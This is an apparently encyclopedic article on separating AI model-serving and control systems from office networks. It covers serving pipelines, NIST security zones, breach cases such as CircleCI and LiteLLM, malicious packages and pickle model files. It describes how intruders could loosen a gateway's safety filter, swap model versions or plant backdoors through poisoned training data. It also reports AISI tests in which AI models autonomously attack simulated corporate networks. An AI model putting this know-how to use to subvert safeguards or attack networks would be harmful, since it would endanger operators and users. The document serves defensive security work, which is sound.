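# Isolating AI serving and control systems from office networks

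## What runs an AI model, and what surrounds it

Isolating AI serving and control systems from office networks is a computer security practice that aims to stop malicious code from spreading from an organisation's ordinary computers to the machines that run its AI models. The office network consists of those ordinary computers and the services on them, including laptops, email, file shares, chat and internal websites. The serving system consists of the computers and software that load a trained model and answer requests. A small group of privileged programs, called control processes, determines what the serving system runs, who may change it and which safeguards apply. An intruder on one laptop has access to one employee's files and passwords, while an intruder in a control process can change what every user of the model receives.

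A company can rarely separate its AI serving and control systems from its office network completely. Engineers write the serving software on laptops, administrators use laptops to repair it, and new models and settings have to be brought in. Isolation therefore mostly means deciding which connections stay open and what each may carry, which requires knowing what the connections are for.

### One request, from the user to the model and back

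A trained language model is stored as a set of large files containing the model weights, the numbers that training produced. For the most advanced models, these files take up terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by the research organisation RAND (2024). To run the model, a program called an inference server or inference engine must load the files into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic.

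A user's request reaches that program through a gateway, which picks an inference engine from a pool, each with its own GPUs. *Lodestar* (2026), a paper on request routing, describes this arrangement. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the gateway the router layer and puts two more layers beneath it: the runtime, which queues requests inside each engine, and the hardware. The router is meant to spread the load, but sending a returning conversation to the same machine as before can avoid repeated computation. While a model processes text, it computes intermediate values for each token (a word or piece of a word), and engines store these values in the KV cache for reuse.

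Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RTP-LLM*, give the steps for the engine that Alibaba runs, which supports about 100 models and processes hundreds of trillions of tokens a day:

1. A program called the Frontend receives the request and turns its text into tokens.
2. The Frontend sends the length of the prompt and some cache keys to a second program, the Master, which replies with the addresses of suitable workers.
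3. The Frontend sends the tokens directly to those workers.
4. A worker queues the request and looks for reusable cache, first in its own memory and then in remote storage. It then processes whatever part of the prompt is new.
5. The worker generates the answer through repeated passes through the model, each one building on the last.
6. The Frontend turns the tokens back into text and streams it to the user.

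So one question passes through several programs, often on different machines. Some operators also split the work between workers that read prompts and workers that write answers, which means the cache has to cross the network too. Each hop needs a program that waits for incoming connections, and anyone on the same network, including an intruder, can try to connect to it.

### One update, from a laptop into service

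Changes follow a different route. A developer edits code on a laptop and sends it to a shared repository. An automated system called the build pipeline tests the code and turns it into packages and containers (a container bundles a program with everything it needs to run). A registry stores the result under a version number. The deployment service then marks that version for release, a scheduler assigns it to particular machines, and those machines fetch the container and start it. New weights usually come from the training computers and go into storage, and a model registry records which files make up each version. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights, and expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres.

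A new model usually includes code as well as data. As Guo and colleagues at Alibaba point out, a release typically contains the weights, a configuration, a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and a reference implementation. Their engine has kept its model-specific part in Python since June 2025, and its loader follows conversion rules that come with each model, so a new model can bring new code into the workers. *When AI Joins the Party Model Integrity Becomes Business Continuity*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, also counts prompts, retrieval indexes, evaluation sets and wrapper code as part of "the model", because a change in any of them can change the output.

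At Alibaba a model passes through six states on its way to users. It starts as available, becomes correctness-ready when its outputs match a reference implementation, and becomes performance-ready when it meets targets for speed and resource use. Engineers then connect it to the surrounding services (integration-ready), give it a restricted share of real traffic (canary-ready), and finally release it (production-ready). These are sensible quality checks, but they do little against a deliberate attacker. A package with a hidden function that stays inactive during testing would match the reference, run fast and behave well on the first share of traffic. If the attacker had also altered the reference implementation, the outputs would match even if the package had changed them.

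### The four zones

The most recent official attempt to map all this is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). NIST published it in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September, so details may still change. The draft adapts its four-zone scheme from earlier NIST work on supercomputers.

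The **computing zone** contains the accelerators and inference servers, joined by very fast networks. The **data storage zone** holds datasets, model files and databases. The **access zone** connects the system to the outside. It authenticates users and administrators, hosts the AI gateway and moves data in and out. The **management zone** runs schedulers, identity management, monitoring and logging, and administrators use it to configure everything else.

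Guo and Tomlinson class an organisation's broader network, including its office network, as external, together with the internet. An employee's laptop therefore belongs outside the access zone and has to connect through it. The management zone also matters for isolation because it gives low-level control over the servers. Each server has a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart the machine, change how it boots and replace its firmware, whatever the main operating system is doing. These controllers connect to the management zone over their own network. Someone who controls that zone can therefore tamper with servers in the computing zone at a level below their software, which ordinary security tools do not monitor.

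The control processes fit onto the map as follows.

| Control process | What it decides | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Which program or model copy runs on which machine | Management |
| Deployment service | Which version goes into service, and when | Management |
| Model registry | Which files count as the approved version | Management for the records, data storage for the files |
| Key service | Which programs may decrypt weights or obtain credentials | Management |
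| Safety-filter configuration | What the gateway blocks in prompts and answers | Management for the settings, access for the filter itself |
| Log configuration | Which events leave a trace, and for how long | Management |

Guo and Tomlinson put schedulers and logging in the management zone and have the gateway work with that zone to filter content. The placements given here for the deployment service, the registry and the key service are inferred from what those programs do. In some applications, such as those built around AI agents, the gateway may run inside the computing zone instead.

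The build pipeline does not clearly belong to any of the four. In many companies it runs on the office side or at an outside provider, because developers use it all day. What it builds runs in the computing zone, so the pipeline is part of the route even where no network cable connects it directly to that zone. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval before a model goes into production, after checking permissions and version control. They mainly want to prevent the accidental release of a wrong or unapproved model. An approver who sees only a version number would not notice that someone had changed the contents.

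### Stolen, altered or stopped

Security specialists sort harms into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these categories to AI. A loss of confidentiality means secrets leak, above all the model's weights. A loss of integrity means someone has tampered with the model, its training data or the infrastructure that trains and runs it. A loss of availability means the service stops.

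Confidentiality, integrity and availability have not received equal attention. Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies already work hard on availability because an outage immediately costs them revenue. RAND's report on confidentiality deals only with the theft of weights and explicitly excludes integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable framework for integrity.

An attacker can corrupt a model through sabotage or subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse at its work, which performance tests can reveal fairly easily. Subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase appears, and then writes insecure code. An intruder in the serving system also has a simpler option. They can leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them, for example by swapping one model version for another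 in the registry or loosening a safety filter at the gateway.

When the danger is incoming code, integrity matters most, partly because harmful code can be very small. A thief has to copy the model's weights out, and RAND considered the size of frontier models a help to defenders because such large copies are easier to monitor or prevent. By contrast, a setting that turns off a safety filter fits in a kilobyte. It also travels inward, a direction the company has to keep open for updates. Corrupting the model itself can take little material too. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

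Altered code also makes the other two harms possible. Code running on an inference server may be able to stop the service or copy the weights, which the server ordinarily holds in usable form while it works. The limits, filters and logs that should prevent or record this are also programs with settings, and an intruder who has taken over the right control process can change them first. Customers report an outage within minutes, but tampering may take much longer to discover. In a hypothetical case by Banerjee and Aarne, which begins with deceptive emails to engineers at an AI company, nine months pass before anyone discovers that the company's coding model has been inserting vulnerabilities into its users' software.

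One objection to putting integrity first is that stolen weights cannot be recalled, whereas a company can restore an altered model from a clean copy if it notices the change and still knows which copy is clean. Another is that Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main threat to integrity and give other routes a lower priority. Their ranking is probably right for an attacker who wants a model with a hidden loyalty. It applies less to one who only wants to turn off the filters, because that attacker doesn't need to influence training.

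### How strong an attacker

RAND's Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, grade a system by the attackers it can withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions along with the resources of each class of attacker. SL1 should stop amateurs, roughly one person with some expertise, several days and up to $1,000. SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, roughly one capable person with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 is for criminal syndicates, comparable to ten experienced people with several months and $1 million, and for insiders, who have far less money but already have access. SL4 is for the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, with 100 specialists, a year, $10 million and the resources of a state. SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with 1,000 people, years of work and up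 to $1 billion, and the definition requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND built the scale around theft, so a system's level is an indirect guide to how well it resists tampering.

### An example company

The later arithmetic uses an invented company with 500 workstations on its office network. Ten of its staff are administrators who are allowed to change the serving system. The system has 40 serving nodes, each of which is one server with its accelerators. Each node runs five services that listen for network connections, for a total of 200. One takes requests from the gateway, one exchanges cache with other nodes, one coordinates work that several nodes share, one reports health and load, and one lets administrators sign in.

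The company serves a single model of 1 terabyte. The master copy is in the data storage zone, and the nodes load it into memory when they start. The control processes run on a few servers in the management zone, while the build pipeline runs on the office side, where the developers are. At first the zones are defined but not enforced. One network connects everything, and any of the 500 workstations can open a connection to any of the 200 services.

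## From an employee's computer to the serving cluster

Any workstation in the example company can connect to any service on the serving nodes, but a service that takes commands usually requires credentials, which are proof of identity such as a password, a key or a token from an earlier login. An intruder who has only a network connection needs to find some. Employees' computers are a good place to look, because people log in from them all day.

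Ten of the 500 workstations belong to administrators. If malware lands on one machine at random, it has a 2 per cent chance of hitting an administrator's. If it lands on 20 at random, the chance of hitting at least one administrator's is about 34 per cent. Attackers can also choose their targets through spearphishing, the sending of deceptive messages tailored to one person or organisation, which RAND describes as very common and cheap per target.

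The other 490 machines matter too, because an administrator who signs in to an ordinary computer can leave credentials in its memory. RAND cites the breach of the Sands hotel company, where attackers broke into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials and used them to compromise the rest of the network.

### Why multi-factor login does not protect an open session

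Multi-factor login asks for a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a physical security key. The check happens once, at the start:

1. The employee enters a password and supplies the second proof.
2. The login server checks both and sends the browser a session token, a long random string that stands for the completed login. Browsers usually store it as a cookie.
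3. The browser attaches the token to every later request, and the server accepts those requests without asking for the password or the second proof again.
4. The token keeps working until it expires or someone cancels it.

Malware on the laptop can copy the token at any time after the second step. Before copying it, the intruder controls one computer and may not know any passwords. The copied token gives them the employee's open session, which they can often use from their own computer. This works because whoever presents the token is wrongly assumed to be the person who logged in.

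A stronger second factor can help against phishing, but not against malware that copies a token after a genuine login, because that token is valid however the employee logged in. According to RAND, criminals charge $400 a month for a phishing service that gets past common forms of multi-factor login, and physical security keys are a good defense against such services because they resist fake login pages.

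Companies can shorten sessions, tie each session to one device, or ask for the second authentication factor again before a sensitive action. These measures make a copied session token less useful on another device, but they work less well against malware that stays on the laptop and acts while the employee is logged in.

### From one account to the servers

Programs also have to log in, usually with a long-lived key. No person is present to supply a second factor, so the key alone is enough. Developers are supposed to keep these keys in a protected store, but copies end up in configuration files and source code. RAND cites 5.5 unprotected secrets per 1,000 commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the code-hosting service. If an intruder finds a key in one employee's files, they can do whatever the program was allowed to do until someone replaces the key.

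Single sign-on increases the damage from one stolen login, because it lets an employee log in once and then open email, chat, the code repository and other internal services. It also improves security, because the company can enforce its login rules and close accounts in one place, and RAND includes it even in the measures for SL1. But an intruder who takes over one employee's session may gain access to every linked service that employee can use, including a console for the serving system if the company has connected one. It is a mistake to accept the same login for reading email and for controlling servers. In the 2022 breach of Uber, an attacker tricked their way past multi-factor login, reached the company's portal for a security product and used it to run code on more machines.

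Administrators' remote access is a more direct route. An administrator typically repairs a serving node from a laptop, over an encrypted connection. The encryption protects commands on their way to the node, but malware on the laptop can read or alter them before they are encrypted. An intruder who controls the laptop can therefore give commands to the node. The company is relying on the laptop being clean, which dedicated administrators' machines are meant to make more likely. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, as RAND recounts it, the attacker entered an employee's personal computer through a flaw in a media program, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. The attacker then recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. Experts also told RAND about "break glass" accounts, which give a few people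 in operations or legal departments emergency access that bypasses many of the usual defences.

An intruder may be able to alter the serving nodes without connecting to them. Using the account of a developer who can change the serving software, they can submit new code. If it passes review and testing, the build pipeline packages it and the deployment service installs it on all 40 nodes. An account that can change deployment settings is quicker, because it can put a different model version into service or loosen a filter without any new code. Both methods work because the company assumes that a change made under an employee's name came from that employee. Blocking every connection between the workstations and the nodes would not stop either one, and the change would look like an ordinary release in the logs.

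### The CircleCI case

A detailed public account of such an attack comes from CircleCI (2023), a company that runs build pipelines for other software companies. Its chief technology officer described the events in this order:

- **16 December 2022.** Malware infected an engineer's laptop, and the antivirus software missed it. The malware stole the cookie of a single sign-on session that the engineer had opened with two-factor login. The attacker could then impersonate the engineer from another location.
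- **19 December.** The attacker probably began exploring the company's systems. The engineer's regular duties included generating access tokens for production, the systems that serve customers, so the attacker could use the same right to get in.
- **22 December.** The attacker copied customers' settings, tokens and keys out of some of the production databases. CircleCI had encrypted this data on disk, but the attacker also took encryption keys from a running process.
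- **29 December.** A customer reported suspicious activity on its GitHub account. Two days later CircleCI began replacing the GitHub tokens of all its customers.
- **4 January 2023.** CircleCI worked out how the attacker had entered. It closed the engineer's access at 16:35 UTC and production access for nearly all employees at 18:30. By 22:30 it had replaced every production machine that might have been exposed, and it told customers that night.

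The attacker took six days to get from the laptop to the customers' secrets. A customer gave the first warning 13 days after the infection, a week after the data was stolen. CircleCI closed the engineer's access on day 19.

Two details apply directly to AI serving. The attacker benefited most from the engineer's right to create credentials, which is easy to overlook when a company lists who can reach its servers. The encryption also failed to protect the data while a program was using it. Model weights encrypted on disk are exposed in the same way once an inference server has loaded them.

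CircleCI reported theft but did not report that the attacker had changed any customer's software. By the time it published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of unauthorised access to their other systems. It could not check this itself because the stolen keys opened systems belonging to other companies. Malwarebytes' *CircleCI* (2023) pointed out that the company also did not explain how the malware reached the laptop. CircleCI's report lists a malicious Mac installer named "PTX-Player", so the engineer may have installed what looked like a media player.

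Afterwards, CircleCI cut the number of employees with production access and required the rest to complete additional authentication steps, to guard against the use of stolen sessions. It also planned to make permissions expire sooner and to replace customers' GitHub tokens automatically and periodically. The company declined to blame the engineer and called the incident "a systems failure".

### Two employee devices at OpenAI

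OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) describes a smaller incident at the company. The infection came from a malicious version of TanStack, an open-source programming library. According to CyberInsider's *OpenAI confirms exposure in recent Shai Hulud supply chain attack* (2026), the attack on the library began on 11 May, as part of a campaign that also compromised projects from the AI developer Mistral AI.

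The malware reached two employee devices on OpenAI's corporate network. From there it gained access to some of the internal source code repositories those employees could use and sent out what OpenAI calls limited credential material. OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, altered its software or used the stolen credentials. An outside forensics firm took part in the investigation, but the published findings are OpenAI's own.

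The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's iPhone, Mac and Windows apps. Operating systems use such certificates to check that an app comes from the company named on it. They are unrelated to the servers that run the models, but an intruder who obtained one could try to pass off a fake app as OpenAI's. OpenAI replaced the certificates as a precaution and asked Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It kept the old Mac certificate valid until then because cancelling it immediately could have stopped legitimate apps from opening. In the meantime, it arranged for Apple's systems to deny approval to new apps signed with the old certificate.

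This attack began like the CircleCI attack, moving from an employee's device to whatever that employee's account could open. It ended at the source code, which in most companies is one step from the build pipeline. OpenAI evidently took the risk of further access seriously, as it cancelled the affected users' sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the deployment of code. It is unknown whether the barriers beyond the repositories would have held, because OpenAI saw no attempt to use the stolen credentials. Protection within the company was also uneven, as the two devices had not yet received settings that would have blocked the malicious download, which OpenAI had begun to introduce after an earlier incident.

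### How much skill the attack takes

Moving through a network has traditionally required a skilled person who can find credentials, try them and decide where to go next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much of this AI models can do alone. Its test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines on four subnets. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

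The model has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones and include reconnaissance, credential theft and lateral movement. The model uses standard security-testing tools and may process up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported further results, including six complete successes in ten attempts by a newer version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* confirms that two versions were in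 use and describes the later one as much stronger. That probably explains most of the difference, though luck could also play a part with only ten attempts.

| Model | Results reported | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | April 2026 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (Anthropic) | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
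| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

The Kimi K3 result comes from a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates the model significantly below the most recent leading models. The result still matters because Moonshot later released the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor or cut off those users.

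Price is also becoming less of an obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full attempt at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. None of these models completed the attack, but even the amateur attacker in RAND's SL1, whose budget is up to $1,000, could afford several attempts. AISI estimated that the two open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills.

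The simulated network is much easier to attack than a well-run company's. AISI gives the model its first foothold and fills the network with vulnerabilities. There are no defenders or defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The lack of a penalty for alarms also makes repeated attempts look more effective than they would be in practice. A model that succeeds three times in ten would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. In a monitored network, the first failure might alert someone who then closes the route.

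In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker took over two other simulated networks that nobody was defending. One modelled a technology company with about 20 machines in seven network segments, including separate ones for workstations and for management. The weaknesses in the paper's exercises included default passwords on network equipment and passwords reused across services, and segmentation is less effective when the same password works in more than one segment.

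All of these tests cover the part of the route that runs through a corporate network. They suggest that a company with reused passwords and nobody watching its alerts should no longer count on intruders lacking skill or time. They provide less evidence about the last step into a serving system, which the published descriptions of these networks do not mention.

### Which of RAND's 38 attack vectors need the office network

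RAND groups 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, into nine categories. It does not sort them by whether they depend on the office network, so the division below is a judgement based on its descriptions.

| Relation to the office network | Number | Attack vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Usually begin with an employee's device or account | 6 | Social engineering; password guessing; exposed credentials; expanding existing access; infected USB devices left for staff to find; physical access to staff devices outside the premises |
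| Can use it, but have other routes | 17 | All four ways of running unauthorised code; all four ways of undermining access control; all three ways of bypassing the main security system; all three kinds of supply chain attack; flaws in machine-learning software; compromise of the machine-learning supply chain; digital access to air-gapped networks |
| Do not need it | 15 | Malicious prompts that trigger code; two ways of reconstructing a model from its answers; side channels; eavesdropping; the five other forms of physical access; all five forms of human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion |

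On this count, separating the office network from the serving system could obstruct at most 23 of the 38 vectors, and attackers could bypass the separation in 17 of those. The count does not reflect how often each vector is used. Social engineering and stolen credentials are everyday attacks, while a military takeover of a data centre, one of the 15 vectors that separation would not obstruct, is very rare. RAND was concerned with theft, so the list also includes two ways of reconstructing a model from its answers, which are of little direct use to an intruder who wants to tamper with the model.

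The 15 need other defences. A bribed administrator, for example, already has permission to cross from the office network to the serving system, so the boundary won't stop them. Supply chain attacks pose a different problem, because the same malicious package can infect a developer's laptop and, if the build pipeline also downloads it, reach the serving nodes without an intruder having to move from the laptop to the nodes.

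## Malicious packages, containers and model files

Engineers and build machines download other people's software every day. An attacker who puts malicious code into one of those downloads can get it into a company's network without breaking in, because the company fetches the code and runs it with its own permissions. Companies that run AI also download container images and trained models, both of which can contain code.

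### How a package comes to run code

A package is ready-made software that developers can build into their own programs. Python developers get most of their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript developers use a registry called npm. A project lists the packages it needs, called dependencies, and a program called a package manager downloads them. It also downloads whatever those packages need, so a project can end up with many packages that its developers never chose. In 2024, for example, ComfyUI's developers warned users of the image-generation program about malicious versions of a package. The package was not one of ComfyUI's core dependencies, but some popular add-ons required it.

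According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the index arrives in new packages, some with names similar to well-known ones. In the attacks the report describes, attackers instead exploited weak release processes or used stolen credentials to add code to popular existing packages.

The malicious code can start at different moments:

- **During installation.** Packages on npm can include scripts that run while the package manager installs them. Anyone who installs an infected package is therefore compromised, as GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) explains.
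- **Whenever Python starts.** Python processes certain startup files each time it starts. Code in one of these files runs even if no program uses the package.
- **When a program uses the package.** The code does nothing until a program imports the package or calls one of its functions.

### PyTorch and Ultralytics

PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running AI models, has a stable version and a nightly version with the latest changes. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed the nightly version on Linux with pip, Python's package manager, received a malicious package called torchtriton.

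The attacker registered a package on PyPI called torchtriton, the same name as a genuine package that PyTorch distributed from its own index. When pip found both, it chose the one on PyPI. According to PyTorch, the malicious program ran only when other code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The program then collected login keys, environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent them out in DNS queries, the lookups that turn internet names into addresses, which many networks allow even when they block other traffic. PyTorch's stable version was unaffected. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent another attack using the old name.

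In December 2024, an attacker compromised four versions of Ultralytics, a library for computer vision models. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found that the attacker had tampered with a cache of files that the project's build pipeline reused. The pipeline then packaged the malicious code and published it as a normal release. For the later versions, the attacker used an old PyPI access token that nobody had revoked. Each of these was available for about eight hours, according to Snyk, a security company.

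The malicious code downloaded and ran cryptocurrency mining software when a program created one of the library's YOLO models. Corgea's advisory, *A number of releases of ultralytics contained malicious crypto miner software*, states that the code was absent from the project's public source. A developer who reviewed that source would not have found it. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that the code was discovered after complaints that the published package differed from the source.

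People notice mining because it uses so much processing power, and Snyk says Google Colab's automated abuse detection also gave an early warning. Code that quietly copied credentials might have gone undetected for longer. The malicious code ran when a program created the model, which a serving program has to do before it can answer requests. A company could therefore have installed the package on a laptop without consequences and first run the malicious code on a server.

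### A worm that spreads through packages

Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, was a worm, meaning malware that spreads copies of itself. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described how it worked in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025):

1. The malware searched an infected environment for credentials, including those for GitHub and the main cloud providers.
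2. It sent them to the attacker and also published them in a public repository.
3. It logged in to npm as the compromised developer and added malicious code to other packages.
4. It published those packages as new versions, ready for the next developers to install.

The worm could therefore reach new publishers without further work from the attacker. GitHub, which runs npm, learned of it on 14 September and removed more than 500 packages, according to *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. GitHub also blocked uploads containing known traces of the malware. Infected packages appeared and disappeared at different times, so there was no single exposure window. CISA advised companies to return to known safe versions from before 16 September, but a company could not rely on that date alone because GitHub had learned of the attack two days earlier.

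Attackers kept using the method after the packages were removed. The TanStack attack that reached two OpenAI employee devices in May 2026 was part of a campaign with the same name. Microsoft later analysed a variant in more than 400 packages from unrelated publishers. The variant's code usually ran before installation finished. Version 12 of npm's package manager makes this harder by turning off installation scripts by default, as GitHub explains. Some popular packages need their scripts, so users can approve them individually. Malicious code elsewhere in a package can still run when a program uses that package.

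### The LiteLLM gateway

LiteLLM is a gateway package that lets a company send requests to models from different providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI that collected cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and access tokens for Kubernetes, a program that many companies use to schedule containers. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported that the malware also spread to Kubernetes clusters. This is especially serious for a serving system because someone who controls the scheduler can start programs on other machines.

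LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack's probable origin to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner used in LiteLLM's build pipeline. Attackers had compromised Trivy, apparently used it to obtain LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and uploaded the malicious packages directly to PyPI. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign had already reached npm and the security company Checkmarx.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700. Over 152 minutes, it is about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate. PyPI concluded that 40 to 50 per cent of installations simply took the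 newest version.

Downloads outnumber victims because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the theft and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company's domain being in the archive does not show whether the attackers used its credentials.

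### How one package reaches laptops and serving nodes

In the example company, suppose that the serving software depends on a package and that the newest version is malicious. The code can then reach the serving nodes in three steps:

1. A developer installs the package on a laptop to test a change. The malware runs there and copies the developer's credentials.
2. The build pipeline installs the same version while it builds the serving container. The malware runs again and copies the pipeline's credentials.
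3. The deployment service sends the finished container to all 40 nodes. The malware can then run on every node, beside the model.

An attacker doesn't need a developer's laptop to bring in a malicious package, because the pipeline can download it directly. In their NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson put AI libraries and development kits in the computing zone, so software from public registries can end up on the most protected machines.

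On a developer's workstation, the npm variant that Microsoft analysed kept running in the background after installation. On a build machine, it stayed inside the running job, where it could use the job's secrets and permission to publish packages. With stolen GitHub credentials, it could also add settings files for the coding tools Claude and Visual Studio Code to a repository. A colleague who later worked on that repository could restart the malware without installing the original package.

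Attackers have also used packages to request new credentials. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. The code read the environment variables of up to 300 other running processes and asked cloud services for fresh access tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). StepSecurity, a security company, said nobody had confirmed whether the services issued any. If they did, replacing the stored passwords would not cancel the new tokens, so an affected company would also have to check which identities its build machines can use.

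### Container images

A container is stored as an image. Most teams build an image by adding their own software to one that someone else has published. Malicious code can enter through the starting image or through a package that the build installs. A company may also download a finished image that already contains malicious code.

LiteLLM was compromised twice in 2026. In March, the official container image was safe because its builders had fixed the version of every package in advance. However, customers who built their own image during the attack and let the package manager choose the newest LiteLLM could receive the malicious version. In October, the attackers took over the release pipeline, so the official image was malicious as well.

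In the October attack, the attackers apparently used stolen tokens for three engineers' GitHub accounts. They changed the pipeline and started the release with one account, approved it with another and deleted records with the third. A rule that a second person must approve each release did not help, because they controlled that person's account too.

The malicious image was available on 21 October from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC under four tags, including "latest" and "main-stable". A tag is a label that the publisher can move from one image to another. If a company's deployment settings specify "latest", a node that restarts may download whatever image has that label at the time, so the company could install the malicious version without anyone deciding to update. An image also has a digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. A company that requests an image by digest gets either exactly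 those contents or an error.

A gateway container is a valuable place to run malicious code because prompts and answers pass through it and it often holds the keys to the models behind it. The October malware included code to steal stored credentials and model settings from the gateway's database. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware could also fetch more code after installation. The attacker could therefore decide later what the infected machine should do, which makes tampering possible as well as theft.

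### Model files that can run code

A trained model consists mainly of numbers, but whether loading one is harmless depends on the file format.

Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. Some instructions create simple values such as numbers or lists. Others call a named Python function with specified values, because a complicated object may need its own function to rebuild it. The format itself does not limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs commands on the computer, and Python will call it while loading the file.

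The rest of the file can still contain a working model, so the weights load and the model answers normally even though the malicious function has run. That function has the same permissions as the program that opened the file, which on an inference server may include access to the weights and the network. PyTorch's standard way of saving models has long used pickle, so pickle files are common.

Pickle files are dangerous even for a company that trains all its own models. Suppose an intruder can change files in the data storage zone but cannot run programs on the serving nodes. If the model is a pickle file, the intruder can add a function call to it, and all 40 servers will run that call when they restart and load the model.

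The safetensors format has no instruction for calling a function, so a model file cannot use one to run code when it is loaded. The file begins with a short description of each table of numbers, giving its name, dimensions, number type and position in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. A loader reads the description, checks that the positions make sense and copies the numbers into memory. A malformed file could still exploit a flaw in a badly written loader, but a simple format leaves fewer places for such flaws.

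The same intruder could still change the numbers in a safetensors file. That could damage the model or give it a backdoor, although it would not let the intruder run commands on the server. Users also cannot tell from the format whether the original developer trained the model honestly.

When code comes with the weights, as it does in the releases Alibaba handles, that code is often the larger remaining risk. If the serving software doesn't yet support the model's design, an engineer may have to let the supplied Python code run, and it can do anything a pickle file could. A company can write its own implementation, or review the supplied code and pin the reviewed version, but engineers may not have time for either when a popular model has just been released.

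Old pickle files need converting, and a converter has to load the file first. The safest place to convert them is a temporary machine with no credentials or network access, which the company deletes afterwards. PyTorch also has a loading mode that permits only a limited set of functions. This mode blocks the simple attack, but its safety depends on the permitted functions being harmless and the loader having no bugs.

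### Fixed versions and hashes

The cases differ greatly in how long the malicious files were available. The figure for agent-framework comes from TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

| Package | Date | Time available | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | December 2022 | About 5 days | Theft of files and credentials |
| Ultralytics, last two versions | December 2024 | About 8 hours each | Cryptocurrency mining |
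| LiteLLM, two versions | March 2026 | 2 h 32 min (PyPI); about 40 min (LiteLLM) | Theft of credentials |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | October 2026 | 1 h 44 min as a package; 2 h 34 min as an image | Theft of credentials; loading of further code |
| agent-framework, first version | November 2026 | 31 min | Theft of credentials; requests for new tokens |

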